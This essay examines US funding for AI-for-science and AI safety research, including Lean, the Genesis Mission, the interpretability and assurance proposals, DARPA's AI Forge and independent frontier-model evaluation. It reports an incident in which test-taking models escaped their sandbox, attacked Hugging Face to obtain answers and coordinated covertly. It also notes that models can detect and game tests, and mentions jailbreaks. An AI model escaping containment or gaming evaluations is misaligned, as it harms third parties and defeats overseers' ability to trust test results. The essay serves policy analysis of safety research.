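Mathematicians can check such results with Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a proof so that a small core program verifies every step. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in optimisation, also passed Lean's check, according to the researcher Sophie Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November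 2026). When a proof passes, mathematicians don't need to check each step themselves, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Lean is a decade older than the focused research organization (FRO) that now develops it. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and volunteers began building its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, in 2017. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich launched the Lean FRO in 2023 with Convergent Research and philanthropic money. Its engineers maintain the language, make it faster and easier to use, and write tools that fill in routine steps of a proof. The FRO's work improved Lean, but AI researchers were already interested in it. Google DeepMind used it for a system that solved Olympiad problems in 2024, only a year after the FRO began.

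Lean shows that companies with enormous computing resources can still depend on a free tool maintained by a small nonprofit, the Lean FRO. The main expense was skilled engineers, which supports the argument that AI-driven science needs more than chips. Lean is weaker evidence for federal funding, because philanthropists paid for the FRO and AI companies now have good reason to contribute.

Mathematics also suits AI companies unusually well, since it needs no laboratory and software can check answers. In biology and materials science, companies have built on public work. AlphaFold used the Protein Data Bank, and DeepMind developed GNoME with a national laboratory. IFP expects companies to keep neglecting research that is unlikely to lead to a product, which might include work on diseases of minor crops.

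This reply makes a stronger case for public data and laboratories than for public chips. If private models are better, the government could buy researchers access to them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends working with companies to provide models as well as computing through NAIRR. But at Georgia Tech, one researcher who switched to a more advanced version of ChatGPT used up an AI institute's monthly budget of $1,000 in a day. Retraining a model or studying its internal workings also requires more access than a chat service usually allows.

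### The Genesis Mission

The main federal alternative to NAIRR is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department is building a platform to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratories. The department says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that more than 15 agencies will contribute and that the Energy Department has selected 278 projects.

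Scientists bring their own questions to NAIRR, whereas Genesis funds challenges that the government has chosen, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of new materials. Genesis also goes further than NAIRR on data and laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes a consortium with companies to prepare the national laboratories' data for AI. Four agencies plan automated labs that scientists could use from anywhere in the country.

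The White House does not say how much of the $5 billion is new. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money for an earlier round came from the Energy Department's regular budget. A 2025 law had added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported in April that agencies leading the work also faced significant budget cuts. If Genesis mostly relabels existing grants, its benefit will have to come from better coordination and shared tools.

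Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* criticised the first set of challenges for its military emphasis. The list the White House published in July is broader. Three of its 18 challenges involve nuclear weapons or tracing nuclear material, and four concern health. According to AIP, Darío Gil, who leads the mission at the Energy Department, told Congress that he would judge it by computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability and their adoption by scientists. The department could improve on all of these without doubling research productivity.

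People connected with FAS had suggested something similar before Genesis began. Ball's 2024 memo proposed that the Energy Department combine datasets, models and self-driving labs. Kraprayoon, an FAS fellow, called for a national mission to speed up science with AI in *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025). Correa's submission came a month after the executive order, but its recommendations on AI for science do not discuss Genesis. They include a safeguard missing from Gil's list of measures. Agencies would pay other scientists to repeat high-impact AI research and would consider bringing in outside auditors to check the most important claims.

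## Why should government pay for AI interpretability and safety research, and how?

Correa's ideas about repeating AI research and auditing its claims would check the results scientists get from AI. In June 2025, two FAS fellows asked the federal government to fund research on a more basic problem, whether anyone can rely on the models themselves. One memo covers interpretability, and the other, by Jam Kraprayoon, covers AI assurance, a broader field that looks for ways to establish that an AI system is reliable and secure enough for its use. Both fellows held FAS's AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, a six-month, part-time program that helps people turn an idea into policy. More than 3,700 people applied for the latest round, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

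### Opaque models and high-stakes uses

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a large language model until it answers questions well. Nobody writes the rules it follows, and even the company that made it cannot easily interpret the numbers. Interpretability researchers look for structure in them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity that represents "Dallas" triggers activity that represents "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers can also strengthen a concept inside a model to see how its behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

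The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* begins its case for public funding with a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI. If AI systems fail unpredictably, the commission wrote, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The memo adds that companies may build systems as capable as people before anyone can explain how they work, in which case the government would have to deploy systems it did not understand or fall behind.

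The fellow also lists faults in current models that interpretability might help fix. Models reason from outdated facts, and engineers who try to edit a single fact often damage the model's other abilities. Attackers can extract secrets that a model memorised in training, and attempts to remove them cause similar damage. Cleverly worded prompts can get around a model's safety training, and developers find these "jailbreaks" only by trial and error. The fellow hopes that research will show where and how a model stores its knowledge, which could allow more precise repairs in each case.

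The commission was worried about unreliable systems, though, and a system can be reliable without anyone understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it acts, because experience had shown what it did. Interpretability matters most where experience and testing cannot show that a system is reliable. A model may behave well in a test because it has detected the test. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a 2026 article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites this problem as a reason to fund assurance research. Some laws also require decisions to be explained, and Amodei gives the example of lenders' mortgage assessments.

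Distrust has not held back adoption of AI the way the commission feared it would. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the government is speeding up its use of AI in some of its most sensitive work, including intelligence. This weakens the claim that agencies need interpretability before they will use AI, but it makes safety research more urgent.

### Research money, joint agreements and a purchasing preference

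The fellow's first recommendation is to fund basic research, though the proposal doesn't specify an amount. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, would name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which was due for an update in 2025. The White House budget office would tell agencies to align their budgets with the plan. DARPA, the NSF and other agencies would then include interpretability in their budget requests, and Congress, which the plan would not bind, would decide whether to provide the money. Agencies could spend it on grants, prizes or commitments to buy a useful tool if someone built one. The fellow also suggests tax credits, which would require Congress to change tax law.

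The government would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Federal security experts would attack a system intended for high-stakes use to find its weaknesses (red teaming), and interpretability researchers would look inside the model for the cause of each weakness and help fix it. This is the most practical of the three recommendations, because the government knows about threats that companies cannot see and researchers would have a specific fault to explain in each project.

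The last recommendation is that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by counting the risk of an opaque system as part of its cost. Suppose an agency has a $10 million bid for an opaque system and an $11 million bid for one whose maker can explain much of its behaviour. The more expensive bid wins if the agency adds $2 million for the risk of the opaque system, but loses if it adds $500,000. Nobody yet knows how to calculate that amount. The fellow concedes that agencies would need a ranking of interpretability and that defining one is "currently challenging", and suggests that the standards agency NIST begin work on common measures.

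A poor measure could lead companies to compete to produce convincing explanations instead of true ones. An agency could reduce this risk by testing what a seller's tools can find. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The agency could run the same exercise on competing systems without ranking them on interpretability in general, although success with planted faults would not guarantee success with natural ones.

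### Kraprayoon's plan for assurance research

Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, asks for research in three areas:

- **Unexpected abilities.** Larger models develop skills that researchers did not predict. Kraprayoon wants a better science of how this happens, and better tests for deception, hacking and knowledge of weapons.
- **Hardware and infrastructure.** A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has the whole model. Protecting them takes specialised hardware, strict access controls and secure supply chains.
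- **AI agents.** Models that act on their own could coordinate without people noticing, or spread one agent's failure through a whole system.

Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix faults that cost them customers, such as a chatbot that serves them badly. But research on unexpected abilities is expensive and brings in little revenue. Defending computing centres against foreign governments may take years and require rival companies to coordinate. If something goes wrong when many agents interact, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has a strong reason to prevent such failures.

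An incident a year later resembled the warning about agents. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models taking a test of hacking skills had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers. According to FAS's fellowship announcement, hundreds of agents had coordinated through unsanctioned message boards. The incident supports part of the market-failure argument, because some of the harm from OpenAI's mistake fell on another company. It supports the point about liability less strongly, because one developer was running all the agents and had an obvious interest in preventing a repeat.

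Kraprayoon proposes that DARPA and the NSF lead a consortium of government, universities and AI companies to organise the research. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to results and full rights to use them commercially. The consortium would use Other Transaction Authority, the flexible contracting power also used for the NSF's X-Labs.

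Other money would go to small, fast grants through existing NSF programmes. Kraprayoon cites a finding that more than 10 percent of projects in an earlier programme of this kind produced "transformative" results, but gives no figure for ordinary grants to compare it with. The government could support FROs for work with clear engineering milestones, such as building secure computing clusters for training large models. A new AI Frontier Science Fellowship would pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and would hire other researchers for fixed terms to run the fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants.

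Kraprayoon says agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to this work. The NSF spends more than $700 million a year on AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence* (the title follows a September 2026 executive order on what to call the technology), so its share would be $35 million to $70 million. At $35 million, the money would not quite cover the fellowship at full size, while $70 million would leave $30 million for everything else. Kraprayoon allows for this by suggesting a fellowship pilot of $5 million to $10 million. At the NSF's mean award of $211,000 a year, $35 million to $70 million would otherwise support about 170 to 330 ordinary grants, and Kraprayoon does not say which work should shrink.

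In its *Response to OSTP RFI*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also asked for research on testing models, securing infrastructure and managing groups of agents. It had surveyed experts on 105 research areas. Its support is not fully independent, since it carries Kraprayoon's memo on its website.

### Will interpretability research work?

Some researchers doubt that more money would buy much understanding. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model through its individual neurons (small units of computation) and the circuits that connect them. They compare this to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a usable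 explanation might fill a paragraph. They argue that an explanation this compressed must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to interpretability's poor record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but its output barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In a language model called BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to different kinds in a new dataset. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the explanation became less accurate when researchers slightly changed the task's format. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, then a leading technique for separating a model's concepts, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful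 requests.

The interpretability memo acknowledges this scepticism and replies that a safety strategy also needs evaluations and controls. That is a good reason to keep interpretability among several lines of research, but it does not address its record so far or how much to spend on it. The reply also fits poorly with a purchasing rule that would reward interpretability in particular.

The argument from compression is less damaging than it looks, because an inspector can find a cracked beam without describing the whole building. Amodei's aim is similar, a scan that is likely to catch a wide range of problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that such a scan might miss rare faults. They favour a different way of studying a model's internals, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest.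 Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison, as Amodei does in Anthropic's work. A federal programme could fund both approaches and compare them on the same faults.

The memo says AI companies project that reliable understanding of a model's internals could take 5 to 10 years. Its source is Amodei's April 2025 essay, which gives one executive's bet rather than an industry forecast. Counting from the essay's date, that means 2030 to 2035. Amodei also set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

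Researchers have made progress since 2025, when Amodei wrote that most neurons in language models mixed many unrelated concepts, and Hendrycks and Hiscott cited such mixing as a reason to doubt the field. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now disputes that neurons are so mixed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these results hold for other models, researchers have a better starting point than either side thought in 2025. They make the 5-to-10-year forecast more plausible but don't confirm it, because knowing what individual neurons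 do is not enough to predict how they will behave together in a new situation.

Both results came from companies, which raises the question of whether taxpayers need to pay. Amodei expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, which gives it a reason to fund the work itself. But a company with such an advantage has less reason to share its best tools, and none to look for faults in a competitor's model on the public's behalf. Amodei also says much interpretability research needs little computing power, which makes it suitable for universities. The case for public money is therefore strongest for independent checks of companies' findings, common tests, and methods that work on any developer's model, and weak for tools a company could sell.

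### AI Forge and the Reliable AI Research Act

The White House's AI Action Plan, published six weeks after Kraprayoon's memo, called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DARPA announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, on 1 June (*AI Forge*, 2026). Its initial research agenda set out 15 challenges, including some on control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set) and some on robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack).

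AI Forge closely resembles Kraprayoon's consortium. It has the same two lead agencies, brings in universities and AI companies, and includes the companies' models and computing. No source shows that the memo caused the resemblance. In its research agenda, DARPA credits the Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors and a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies. FAS welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability and noted that it had published ideas on the subject, but did not claim credit for that part of the plan.

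Universities compete for AI Forge money with a five-page abstract, and each may submit only one per round. A council invites some teams to present their proposals and then selects the winners, who have 12 months to do the work. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's competition site, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project. That is about seven times what an average NSF award pays in a year, and the programme supplies computing separately. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and teams should release their results under open-source licences.

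The 12-month term is a weakness because it suits a demonstration better than the multi-year work that Kraprayoon thought companies would neglect. DeepMind's researchers needed months to explain part of one task, and a university team might spend half the year hiring. Successful teams could, however, apply again.

The size of the programme is also uncertain. Neither DARPA's nor NSF's *AI Forge* page gives a total budget. In its request for information, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more. Ten awards at the first-round limit would cost $15 million, well below the $35 million to $70 million that the NSF alone would contribute under Kraprayoon's formula. Nearly 130 responses from universities show clear demand, but the programme's site listed no active projects in August 2026. By November the programme had published nine challenges for a second round,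 including a new group on AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

Congress has done less. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* on 3 December 2025. It would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness. The bill would authorise $10 million for 2026 to 2030, according to the bill tracker Congress.wiki. If that is the total, it comes to $2 million a year, little more than the funding for one AI Forge project. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to another tracker, PolicySoup.

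The interpretability memo had listed prizes among its funding options, but so had many other proposals, and nothing in the bill's record connects it to FAS. Prizes also bring back the problem of measurement, because judges can easily tell whether a team has found a planted fault, but not whether it has explained a model's reasoning correctly. Small teams also have to pay their staff before they win anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill as a first step and wants Congress to fund assurance research on a larger scale.

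### From research to assessment

Government also needs people who can judge AI models before companies release them. In April 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped lead a letter from more than 80 organisations, including OpenAI and Amazon, that asked Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI standards and testing, including work at the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Correa warned that it would be "a shortsighted mistake" to "pinch pennies". CAISI still had a very limited budget when FAS published its memo *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI* on 9 October 2026, according to the memo.

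The executive order in the title set up a voluntary, classified process for assessing how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the tests, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to selected "trusted partners". The October memo objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

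It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would assign a model to a centre, whose staff would test it in an isolated computing environment. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that they could not tell. The NSA director would still make the decision, but with a written technical record from people outside the agency.

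The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year and need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the annual limit that Congress sets for the Defense Department's centres. If spending rose in step with the number of evaluations, each evaluation would cost roughly $1.3 million to $1.7 million. These are rough planning figures, and the memo says the department and the centres would have to produce a proper estimate.

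The centres would be independent of AI companies, whose money they could not take for this work. They would be less independent of the government, because their funding would come from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to criticise a standard that their sponsor had helped to write, and the public could not read their classified reports. The memo admits that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still improve on the present arrangement.

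Better assessors would also need better methods. DARPA warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and game it, so a centre might approve a model that behaves differently in use. AI Forge is funding research on this problem but bars federally funded centres from its projects, so those centres would have to learn from what the universities publish.

Another FAS memo, published on 28 September 2026, proposes an independent AI evaluation clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, help fund them and assign auditors to audits. A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict ones, and an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors, they would not have to depend on a developer they had criticized for their next job.
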